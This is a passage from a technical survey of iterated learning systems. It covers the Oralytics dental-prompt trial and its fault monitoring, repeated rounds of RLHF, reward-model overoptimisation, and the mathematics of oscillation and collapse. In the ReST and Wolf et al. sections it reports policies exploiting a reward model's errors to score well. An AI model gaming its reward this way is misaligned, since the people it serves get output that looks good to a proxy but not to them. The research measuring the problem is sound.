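Viewing time is easy to measure for every user, but it counts an hour that someone enjoyed the same as an hour that they regret. When Zhang and colleagues gave play time more weight in the reward, time in the app rose by only 0.04 percentage points over the standard BatchRL-MTF, while positive interactions fell by 0.24 points. They suggest that a policy can raise play time simply by recommending longer videos. Rewarding the share of each video that people watch favours short videos instead, because they are easier to finish.

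Giving more weight to likes, comments and shares worked better, with time in the app 2.55 per cent above the benchmark and positive interactions 9.65 per cent above it. Such reactions are rare but may be a stronger sign of what people want. Matveev and colleagues go further, adding 1 to the reward for a like and only 0.1 for playing a whole track.

In the YouTube tests, the number of videos watched and the time spent watching didn't rise together. Importance weights led people to watch more videos but not for longer, and the top-K correction led them to watch for longer but open slightly fewer videos. Chen and colleagues interpret both changes as improvements for users. But a return that covers 4 to 10 hours can't measure whether someone comes back next month or regrets staying up to watch. Training language models directly on users' reactions has the same problem.

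### Who took part in Oralytics and how it learned

Oralytics is a phone app that works with a Bluetooth toothbrush to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of the app that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days.

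Twice a day, the policy decided whether to send a prompt before each of the participant's usual brushing times. A prompt might offer a chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity, or it might answer a question about dental care or comment on recent brushing. The policy took into account the time of day, the past week's brushing and prompts, and whether the participant had opened the app the day before.

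The reward was

$$R = Q - C,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the brushing that followed and $C$ is a cost for sending a prompt. The cost was zero if the participant had received few prompts lately. It rose if they had received many, and it could rise further if they were already brushing well. The designers included it because frequent prompts may annoy people or teach them to ignore later ones. It let a simple bandit algorithm, which otherwise considers only the immediate result, take some account of the future.

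Oralytics used a form of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a prompt. The algorithm keeps a distribution of plausible values for the advantage of sending a prompt in the current state. The ordinary version draws one value from that distribution and sends a prompt if the value is positive. If the best estimate is 2 seconds of extra brushing, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, it sends a prompt about 69 per cent of the time. Oralytics used a smoother version and kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, so both actions continued to occur in every state and researchers could compare them after the trial.

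The algorithm retrained every Sunday morning on all participants' data so far. The rule that turned a participant's state into a probability stayed fixed between updates, although Trella and colleagues call the algorithm online. About two dozen people took part at a time, so each update used some 340 new decisions. The whole trial produced about 11,000 decisions, compared with 11 million interactions in Tencent's dataset.

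Because there was so little data per person, the algorithm learned one policy for all participants instead of one each. In a simulation based on the trial, the shared policy reached an average brushing score of 69.7, compared with 69.4 for separate policies. Simulation noise doesn't explain the difference, but it would hardly affect anyone's dental health.

### Algorithm fidelity and fallback procedures

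Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, use the term algorithm fidelity for a learning algorithm's two responsibilities in a trial, which are to protect participants and to preserve the scientific value of the data. An algorithm that sends 20 prompts a day fails to protect participants. One that chooses sensibly but doesn't record its probabilities fails to preserve the data's value, because researchers may be unable to reconstruct those probabilities later. Oralytics saved each state, action, reward and probability, along with random seeds and code versions, so its researchers, unlike YouTube's engineers, didn't have to estimate the behaviour policy from the logs.

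The team sorted possible faults by urgency:

- **Red** faults threaten participants or the data themselves, such as far too many prompts or a database that stops saving records.
- **Yellow** faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, but a fallback keeps the service running.
- **Green** faults need documentation so that researchers can allow for them in later analyses.

The main safeguard was a schedule prepared in advance. Each morning the system chose actions for the rest of the participant's 70 days, and the app downloaded them the next time the participant opened it. The system used current information to choose the first day's actions. For the following two weeks, it assumed that brushing would stay as it was and that the participant wouldn't open the app. After that, it chose between the two actions at random with equal probability. If no new schedule arrived, the phone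 followed the last one it had.

The system had two other fallbacks. If it couldn't build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. If new data were missing or malformed, it stored them but left them out of the Sunday update.

The trial used all three. The service that ran the algorithm went down twice, for two days each time. The outages affected 23 and then 24 participants, whose phones kept using their stored schedules. Three failures to read the internal database affected seven participants in total. On eight days, the system failed to get app data for one participant. The team traced one such failure to growing enrolment, which had pushed the system over a limit on requests per minute.

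Some faults got past the automatic checks. Clinic staff noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program hadn't waited long enough for its output and had sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed this the next business day. By spring 2024 the algorithm itself had caused no red faults, but data from seven of the 79 participants had been saved incorrectly and were unusable. Fidelity in this sense covers only what the algorithm controls or causes, not faults in the rest of the software.

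*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, a similar trial aimed at reducing cannabis use among young adults. The MiWaves team had more time to build its monitoring system, which checked automatically for red faults that Oralytics staff checked by hand. If an update failed, MiWaves went back to the last working policy, as it did when a server ran out of memory mid-update. But on the trial's first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, the algorithm didn't receive the change, and one person got a decision meant for another. Monitoring in either trial did not detect an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside its limits.

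### What the trial found

An algorithm that chooses at random can appear to have learned something purely by chance. To check for this, the Oralytics researchers took 16 states and, for each one, built a simulation in which prompts had no effect in that state. They ran the algorithm in each simulation 500 times and compared its estimates with those from the real trial.

The algorithm learned that evening prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, and chance was an unlikely explanation. It also learned that morning prompts did not help people who already brushed almost long enough, had received several prompts and had opened the app. Morning prompts appeared to help poor brushers who had received several prompts and not opened the app, but the simulations produced similar patterns by chance. This is evidence that the algorithm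 learned, but how much the prompts improved dental health was a question for the trial's separate main analysis.

A more basic problem was that prompts often arrived too late. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, a later analysis of the trial's data, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 half-days on which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, and found that the brushing came first in 47.6 per cent of them. Prompts were timed from the usual brushing times that participants gave at enrolment, and the system never changed those times. (Prompts arrived at the reported times according to this paper, but up to an hour earlier according to the trial's other papers.) The algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt but not when, and the late prompts probably made prompting look less effective than it could have been.

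The follow-up trial instead sends prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5 and learns each person's brushing times. Among the first 20 people to finish, brushing followed within three hours of the learned times in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 48.8 per cent for the times people had reported. These figures measure only timing, so it is not yet known whether people brush better.

### Approving and reversing a change

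In both fields, people approve the procedure that produces new policies, and routine updates then go ahead without anyone approving each policy. People intervene when they want to change the procedure.

| | YouTube | Tencent | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for an update | Recent logs from several recommenders | Three days of sessions | All decisions so far, growing by about 340 a week |
| Update interval | Data arrive every several hours | One day | One week |
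| Check on a new design | Live test on a small share of users | Offline estimate, then a live test | Simulations, a pilot with 10 people, ethics review and registration |
| If something goes wrong | Return test users to the production policy | Return test users to the earlier policy | Stored schedule, or prompts at random |

A company can approve a new design based on its own tests, but Oralytics needed approval from a university ethics board. Rules for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health also required the team to register the design in advance. Changing the algorithm partway through would have made it hard for other scientists to know what treatment participants had received. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, therefore treat each trial as one deployment in a longer cycle. Data from each trial help build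 a simulation of participants, which researchers use to compare new designs and choose one for the next trial. By this definition, the roughly 40 weekly policies of Oralytics count as a single deployment.

Undoing an update also takes longer in a trial. A platform can switch users back to an earlier policy on its own servers, but a phone in the Oralytics trial kept its old schedule until the participant opened the app, so a corrected schedule could take days to reach someone who rarely opened it. A platform could also have fixed badly timed prompts in its next release, whereas Oralytics kept the same reported brushing times until the trial ended.

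## Repeated rounds of RLHF

The Oralytics team had to choose its learning procedure before the trial began and keep it unchanged throughout. Developers of language models can change theirs at the start of every round, deciding which human judgements to keep, which reward model to use and which version of the policy to train further. In experiments, these decisions have determined whether the policy improved steadily or got worse in its second round and never recovered.

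### Weekly rounds with paid raters

A reward model learns from people's ratings of responses by the policy that existed at the time. The 2024 survey *RLHF Deciphered* points out that the first policy's responses mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model sees few very good ones. As training raises the policy's scores, the reward model's predictions agree less well with people's preferences. Developers therefore collect judgements of the improved policy's responses and retrain both the reward model and the policy. The survey calls this effective but expensive and slow. Its two early examples are OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising text and a project at Anthropic.

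At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues updated the reward model and the policy about once a week (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Meta later followed a similar schedule. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both companies gave each new model to crowdworkers, who talked to it and supplied new preferences. A bad update could waste a week of labels, but it didn't reach the public. The loop also worked outside chat. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with agents that build towers on request. The first round used 55,000 episodes with people, and the second reward model trained on data from both rounds.

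*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of its chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and added about 1.5 million from public datasets. The early versions used rejection sampling, in which the largest model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the policy learned to imitate it. Meta later added a second step after rejection sampling, training with PPO, a standard online reinforcement-learning algorithm.

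At first, Meta trained each version only on responses from the previous one. V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. From the next version on, Meta included the best responses from all earlier rounds. It says this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. Every new version started from the base model, and during PPO the KL penalty measured distance from the original policy instead of the previous one.

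### ReST and a reward model that stays the same

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) took their loop directly from growing-batch reinforcement learning and tested it on machine translation. In a Grow step, the current policy writes many translations of each sentence and a reward model scores them. In an Improve step, the policy trains on the translations that score above a threshold. Because generating text takes a lot of compute, several Improve steps reuse the same batch with rising thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The improved policy then begins the next Grow step. The original human translations stay in the training mix to keep the policy from drifting too far.

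On a German–English benchmark, ReST raised the average reward from 70.9 with ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step. PPO reached 71.6 with a similar amount of data. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to supervised training, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They scored one Grow step highest. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the second Grow step gave the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model between Grow steps on people's judgements of the latest translations, as Anthropic and Meta did with chat responses. A second Grow step without new judgements doesn't count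 as another deployment if deployments are counted by the number of distinct models whose responses people have labelled.

### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Retraining the reward model should reduce overoptimisation, but Anthropic and Meta could not easily repeat the whole process under different conditions to see how much each decision mattered. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) made such comparisons practical by replacing the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models used to train it had only 70 million, or 160 million in some runs, so that they would make mistakes that could be measured against the gold model.

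Each of the four rounds went as follows.

1. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
2. A new small reward model trained on these choices, in some runs together with earlier ones.
3. The policy trained against the small reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.
4. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions, to reveal any overoptimisation.

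The researchers ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

The KL penalty was very weak. With $\beta = 0.0001$, even a KL divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so at that divergence the trained policy makes each token of its responses at least twice as likely, on average, as the original policy did. Llama 2 used a $\beta$ of 0.005 or 0.01, though the comparison is rough because the reward scales differ. The study therefore examines overoptimisation when almost nothing except the quality of the reward model limits it.

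In round 1, the gold score fell sharply once the divergence passed about 200, and became negative. By round 4, it stayed positive at the same divergence under all three ways of combining the data. The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The average scores show only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues also put the two models' scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. The difference between the distributions grew again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

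### Which judgements to keep

By round 4 there are four batches of 1,000 comparisons each. The reward model can train on the latest batch, on all 4,000 comparisons, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all four batches. Training on all 4,000 gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. The sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample made little further difference.

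Old judgements are worth keeping partly because they cover behaviour the latest policy no longer shows. Suppose the original model is sometimes rude, and the first batch of judgements trains the reward model to score rudeness low. The policy from round 1 is then polite, so the second batch contains almost no rude responses. A reward model trained only on that batch gets little data showing that people dislike rudeness. If the next policy starts from the original model, it may be rude again. Llama 2's trouble with rhymes may have had a similar cause, although there the missing data were examples for the policy to imitate.

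However, the amount of data seems to matter more than its age, because the sample also covered old behaviour but hardly beat the latest batch. Wolf and colleagues did not try 4,000 fresh comparisons from the latest policy, which would have separated the two explanations. Keeping everything is sensible either way, because the only drawback of reusing old judgements is a longer training run for the reward model.

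### Combining reward models

Four rounds also produce four reward models, and a developer can combine their scores instead of pooling the data. Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 2, 3 and 9, and all give response B a 4. The mean favours A, at 4.7 to 4. Using the minimum, which Wolf and colleagues call worst-case optimisation, favours B, at 4 to 2, and so protects against choosing a response that only one model rates highly. A developer can also average the models' parameters into a single model, which avoids running all of them on every response.

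With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these combinations clearly beat using the latest model alone. The results were nearly identical up to a divergence of about 50, and averaging the parameters helped a little at moderate divergences. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum both improved substantially, and by round 4 they came close to pooling all the data. Each reward model in a combination had learned from a different policy's responses, so the older ones had to score text unlike their training data. Larger models may do this better, but the study doesn't test that explanation directly.

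### Where to restart the policy

A new round can start from the original supervised model, as Anthropic's did, or from the last round's policy. A third method, linear interpolation towards initialisation (LITI), starts from a point between the last round's starting parameters and its final ones:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

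Setting $\eta = 1$ gives the last policy.

Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. Runs that continued from the last policy overoptimised again in round 2 and did not recover; their mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Runs that used the same kind of sampled data but restarted from the original model improved in every round. LITI also improved from round to round on average, and did better with the larger reward model, but individual runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover with it.

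Restarting discards everything the last policy learned, including its mistakes, while the corrected reward model keeps the information people supplied. But it also limits how far the policy can get, because every round starts from the same point and has the same number of steps. The starting point matters a great deal because training stops long before the KL-penalised optimum and the penalty is so weak. In theory, the optimum itself depends on the reference policy and not on where training starts.

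Overoptimisation is hard to undo because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces, and these become less varied as training continues. If the probability of a good kind of response has fallen to one in a million, 100,000 samples have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it, and even a perfectly accurate reward model can't reinforce a response the policy never produces. The next batch of comparisons is also less informative, since choosing between two nearly identical bad responses reveals little about what people want.

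*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) used a similar recipe on a much larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each round used new prompts and retrained the base model on the data from all rounds so far. For each prompt, two early versions and the latest one together wrote 200 responses, and a judge chose the best for training. The model's score, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, rose from 7.94 after the initial supervised training to 8.22 after ten further rounds. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct scored 8.25, but it was trained with millions of human annotations, compared with 9,000 for ALMA. Including early versions in the sampling barely helped on one benchmark, where the score was 7.55 with them and 7.53 without, though sampling from the latest version alone produced more invented facts.

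### Oscillation and collapse with a moving reference

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show mathematically that repeated alignment can go wrong even if every preference is known exactly. They study identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, for a fixed list of possible responses to one prompt. The policy after round $t$ gives response $i$ a probability proportional to

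$$\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\; e^{\,w_t(i)/\beta}.$$

Here $w_t(i)$ is the chance that people prefer response $i$ to one drawn from that round's data. The number $\alpha$ says how far the reference policy moves: 0 keeps the original reference, and 1 replaces it with the latest policy. A share $\lambda$ of the responses that people compare comes from the latest policy, and the rest from a fixed source. As before, a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. (The paper's own $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.)

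The policy can oscillate when majority preferences form a cycle. Imagine three equally large groups of raters. The first ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Everyone is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
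|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After round 3 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| After round 6 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After round 8 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

When the policy favours A, most comparisons involve A, so C, which beats A, wins often and becomes more likely. Then B does well because it beats C, and after that A does well again because it beats B. The policy keeps cycling in this way, and each swing is larger than the last.

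If $a$ is the amount by which each majority exceeds one half, here 1/6, and the original reference and the fixed source both treat the three responses equally, the policy fails to settle whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

This condition always holds when the reference moves fully and any of the data comes from the latest policy, however strong the penalty. With a fixed reference, the left-hand side is 0.93 in the example, so small swings die out. Lowering $\beta$ below 0.096 would bring the oscillation back even with a fixed reference.

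Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2} \rVert < 1,$$

where $P$ is the table of preference probabilities and the norm measures how strongly they depart from one half. In the example, with a fixed reference and all data from the latest policy, this requires a $\beta$ above 0.144. Developers can meet the condition by strengthening the penalty, holding the reference closer to the original, or mixing in data from a fixed source.

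Preferences without cycles can cause collapse instead. A fully moving reference, like the moving anchor described earlier, multiplies the odds between two responses by the same factor every round. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first response and $\beta = 0.1$, its probability rises from 50 to 99.3 per cent in five rounds, and the response that 40 per cent of people prefer almost disappears. With a fixed reference, the first response would stay at 73 per cent. A partly moving reference slows and limits the collapse, but with $\alpha = 0.9$ the limit is still above 99.99 per cent. For longer lists of responses that people rank in a consistent order, Chen and colleagues identify $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ as the quantity that drives the concentration.

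In both examples, the policy loses variety while following accurate preferences, even though no reward model is wrong, whereas the earlier problem with a moving anchor was that it preserved errors. Wolf and colleagues' worst runs also became less varied, in a similar setting. They continued from the last policy, collected comparisons from it and used a very weak penalty.

Chen and colleagues checked their predictions on preference tables built from a public dataset with human ratings. Cycles appeared in 118 of the tables, and 4,924 had a strongly consistent order. The policies oscillated or collapsed more as the reference moved further or the penalty weakened. But the researchers built each table by picking a quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, at random for each pair of responses, which can produce cycles that don't exist in any rater's preferences. They ran 3,000 rounds on lists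 of four responses and trained no language model. The results support the mathematics but don't show how common such cycles are among real users.

### The model's own responses or existing ones

A developer who restarts each round must still choose whose responses people compare. On-policy data, which come from the current model, show its mistakes, but a weak model rarely writes anything good. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either the models' own responses or responses from a public dataset. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds of data. The table shows how often each model then beat a set of reference responses, adjusted for length.

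| Data in rounds 1 and 2 | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which Meta had already aligned, did best with its own responses in both rounds. Phi-2 did best with existing ones. Zephyr did best with existing responses in the first round and its own in the second, and it scored 14 points lower with its own in both.

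Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, then good examples to refine what it has learned. They tested this on Zephyr using responses written by Llama-3, which were better than the existing responses but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, while the existing ones raised it by 12.7. After a first round on the existing responses, a second round added 8.6 points with Llama-3's responses and 3.0 with more of the existing ones.

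They also propose a simple check before each round. The judge compares the model's own responses with existing ones to the same prompts, and if the model wins more than half the time, the developer switches to training on the model's responses. Zephyr won 40 per cent of comparisons at the start and 66 per cent after a round on existing data, so the check correctly predicted the switch. But the check can fail. After a round on its own responses, Zephyr won 58 per cent, yet existing data still helped it more. With a different training method, SLiC-HF, Llama-3 won 66 per cent after a round on existing data, but training on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent. The stage also depends on the dataset and the judge, so the same model can be in the first stage with one dataset and in the second with another.

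### How far simulated judges can stand in for people

Wolf and colleagues, Yasunaga and colleagues and Sun and colleagues all used a model as the judge. Some of their experiments would otherwise have needed more human judgements than most research groups could pay for. For a single configuration with eight seeds, Wolf and colleagues needed 32,000 comparisons for training and about 1.3 million gold scores to track overoptimisation. A simulated judge also applies the same standard in every round, so a change in the gold score can't come from a change in the raters.

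People are less consistent. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with the human choice on only 63 per cent of new comparisons. Agreement was 81 per cent when raters called one response significantly better and 55 per cent when they saw almost no difference.

Whether further rounds help can depend on noise in the labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset with three rounds of DPO on new responses. In the three-round version, a preference model trained once on the original dataset labelled the new responses. The researchers then reversed some of the original labels at random. The table shows how often the trained model beat the starting model, according to a separate gold model.

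| Reversed labels | DPO on fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

With accurate labels, three rounds beat one run on fixed data, even though they used no new judgements. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the separate preference model, which learned the preferences more accurately than DPO did. With 45 per cent of the labels reversed, each round made the policy worse. That is an extreme amount of noise, enough to shrink a preference shared by 90 per cent of raters to 54 per cent. The preference model also never changed, so its errors carried over from round to round. Fresh judgements from people might have corrected some of them.

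A simulated judge also has its own faults. In Wolf and colleagues' study, the small reward models learned to imitate the gold model, including any errors it makes about human preferences. A rising gold score therefore shows that the reward models are getting closer to the gold model, but people would not necessarily like the responses better. A similar gap appeared in ReST, where the second Grow step raised the learned reward but not the human ratings.

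Work with human raters gives some support to the advice to keep old data and restart from an early model. Anthropic and Meta both did this, though neither published a comparison like the one by Wolf and colleagues. The number of useful rounds is much less certain. Gains may have faded after three rounds because the batches were small (1,000 comparisons) and so were the reward models (70 million parameters). ALMA's scores kept rising for ten rounds.

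## How many rounds preference learning needs

Huang and colleagues' lower bound grows with the horizon, because an early policy may never reach the later states of a long task. In RLHF, a prompt and its whole response make up a single step, and prompts come from users or a fixed list regardless of the policy. The first batch can therefore include every kind of prompt, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many rounds RLHF needs.

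Low regret also requires fewer policy changes when each decision has only one step. Linear MDPs need on the order of $dH\log T$ changes, where $H$ is the horizon. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) puts the number at about $d\log T$ for the one-step case.

Good responses can still be very rare. If a correct solution takes 30 steps of reasoning and the model gets each step right half the time, about one response in a billion is fully correct. Treating the response as a single action does not change that probability, so the problem becomes poor coverage instead of a long horizon.

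### Rounds of pairwise comparisons

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two of $K$ arms and sees only which one wins. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) divides $T$ such comparisons into $B$ batches. An arm's gap is the best arm's probability of beating it minus one half, and the regret of a comparison is the average gap of its two arms. If the best arm beats two other arms 60 and 70 per cent of the time, their gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so comparing them with each other adds 0.15 to the regret.

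In batch $r$, their simplest algorithm compares every remaining pair about $T^{r/B}$ times and drops any arm that clearly loses to another. With a million comparisons and six batches, each pair gets 10 comparisons, then 100, then 1,000 and so on. The expected regret is at most of order

$$K\,T^{1/B}\log(TKB)\sum_j \frac{1}{\epsilon_j},$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the gap of arm $j$. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the factor $T^{1/B}$ is unavoidable. The same factor appears for ordinary batched bandits, so learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards does not change how regret depends on the number of rounds.

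About $\log T$ rounds, or 14 for a million comparisons, are enough to come close to a learner that adapts after every comparison. The first algorithm's regret still has an extra factor of $K$. A follow-up by the same researchers, *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), removes this factor from the part of the regret that grows with $T$. The follow-up also notes that no algorithm can match this performance with far fewer than $\log T/\log\log T$ rounds.

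These results assume that one arm beats every other arm more often than not, which fails when majority preferences form a cycle. They also include the loss from every bad arm shown during learning, but a developer who pays raters to judge test responses may care only about the final model. With ten candidate responses, that developer could compare all 45 pairs many times in a single batch and pick the winner. But nobody can list every response a language model might write, so the developer has to sample responses from some model. The choice of model determines what the developer can learn from the comparisons.

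### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO in rounds. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of a response and $\theta$ says how strongly the policy favours each feature. The starting model has $\theta = 0$. The target $\theta^*$ gives the best policy under the KL penalty and lies within a distance $R$ of zero. The error $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the learned $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

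People compare two responses to the same prompt, so a comparison provides information about a feature only if the responses differ in it. Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage through $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$, the matrix that records how much the features of a policy's responses vary around their average for each prompt:

$$C_{\pi\to\pi^*} = \min\{C : \mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi)\}.$$

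Responses from the target policy vary at most $C$ times as much as responses from $\pi$ in every direction of feature space. A small $C$ means good coverage. The local coverage $C(r)$ is the largest $C$ among all policies within distance $r$ of the target.

Suppose the only feature is whether a response includes a worked example. The starting model includes one in 1 per cent of its responses, and the target policy in half. About 2 per cent of the starting model's response pairs then differ in this feature, compared with 50 per cent of the target policy's, so $C$ is about 25. If one round of training raises the model's share of responses with a worked example to 20 per cent, $C$ falls to about 1.6, and each comparison in the next batch is far more likely to be informative.

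In general, if the policy is within $r_k$ of the target and people label a batch of $n$ pairs from it, the next policy is, with high probability, within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}.$$

The number $A$ combines the dimension, the penalty strength and some logarithmic terms. A smaller error improves coverage, which reduces the next error. The table applies this rule to the worked-example feature, with $A$ set to 100 for illustration.

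| Bound on the error | Batches of 100 | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| After round 1 | 5.0 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | – | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| After round 3 | – | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Two batches of 10,000 comparisons lower the bound to about 0.10, which would take about 240,000 comparisons in a single offline batch. After the second batch, more rounds of the same size hardly help, because coverage is already nearly perfect and the batch size limits the precision. Wolf and colleagues observed a similar levelling-off.

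Kim and colleagues' algorithm trains each new policy on the latest batch alone. Other versions of online RLHF, such as the one in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), add each batch to a single dataset, which should allow later rounds to keep improving precision. In both versions, a developer can keep the original model as the reference policy throughout.

### Comparisons needed offline and on-policy

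If all the comparisons come from the starting model, no method can avoid needing, in the worst case, at least on the order of

$$n_{\text{offline}} \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

of them, where $C$ is now short for $C(R)$. Kim and colleagues prove this with a single prompt and $d$ possible responses. The target policy gives all the responses similar probabilities, but the starting model makes some of them very rare, and a learner needs many samples to see those at all. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage takes the place of $C$.

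Kim and colleagues summarise the on-policy requirement as $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At an error of 0.01, offline learning multiplies $C$ by 10,000 and on-policy learning by only about 4.6. Their full result is less dramatic, because even perfect coverage does not remove the noise in people's choices. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total is

$$n_{\text{on-policy}} = \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

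With $R=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=1{,}000$, offline learning needs 10 million comparisons and on-policy learning needs 1 million, a tenth as many. If $C$ is a million instead, offline learning needs 10 billion and on-policy learning needs 6.9 million, a reduction by a factor of about 1,450. Rounds therefore help most when the starting model covers the target poorly.

The number of rounds is of order $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, which is about 7 in both cases. If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, about $\ln R$ rounds suffice, however small the final error has to be. The batches then start large and shrink each round, except for the last, which is large again. The developer needs many comparisons early on because informative pairs are rare, and many at the end because the required precision is high.

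### Batches that are too small

The guarantee applies only if the number of comparisons in each batch is at least about $C$ times factors such as the dimension. In the table, a batch of 100 is too small, because the error bound after one round is larger than the error at the start.

In a batch of 50 pairs, there is a 37 per cent chance that no pair differs in the worked-example feature, in which case the batch provides no information about it. If exactly one pair differs, the result depends on one person's choice. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the target in this example corresponds to 61 per cent of people preferring a response with a worked example, so there is a 39 per cent chance that the label favours the response without one. If it does, the policy that best fits that single label includes worked examples about once in 10,000 responses, and the next 50 pairs have only about a 1 per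 cent chance of containing one. The next batch is therefore unlikely to correct the error, as in the news app, where ten unlucky recommendations ended the science articles.

More rounds don't necessarily provide an escape. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study a method that seeks a policy no other policy can beat, which makes sense even when preferences form cycles. They construct a case in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy stays a constant distance from the solution in all of $T$ rounds with batches of $n$, as long as

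$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}.$$

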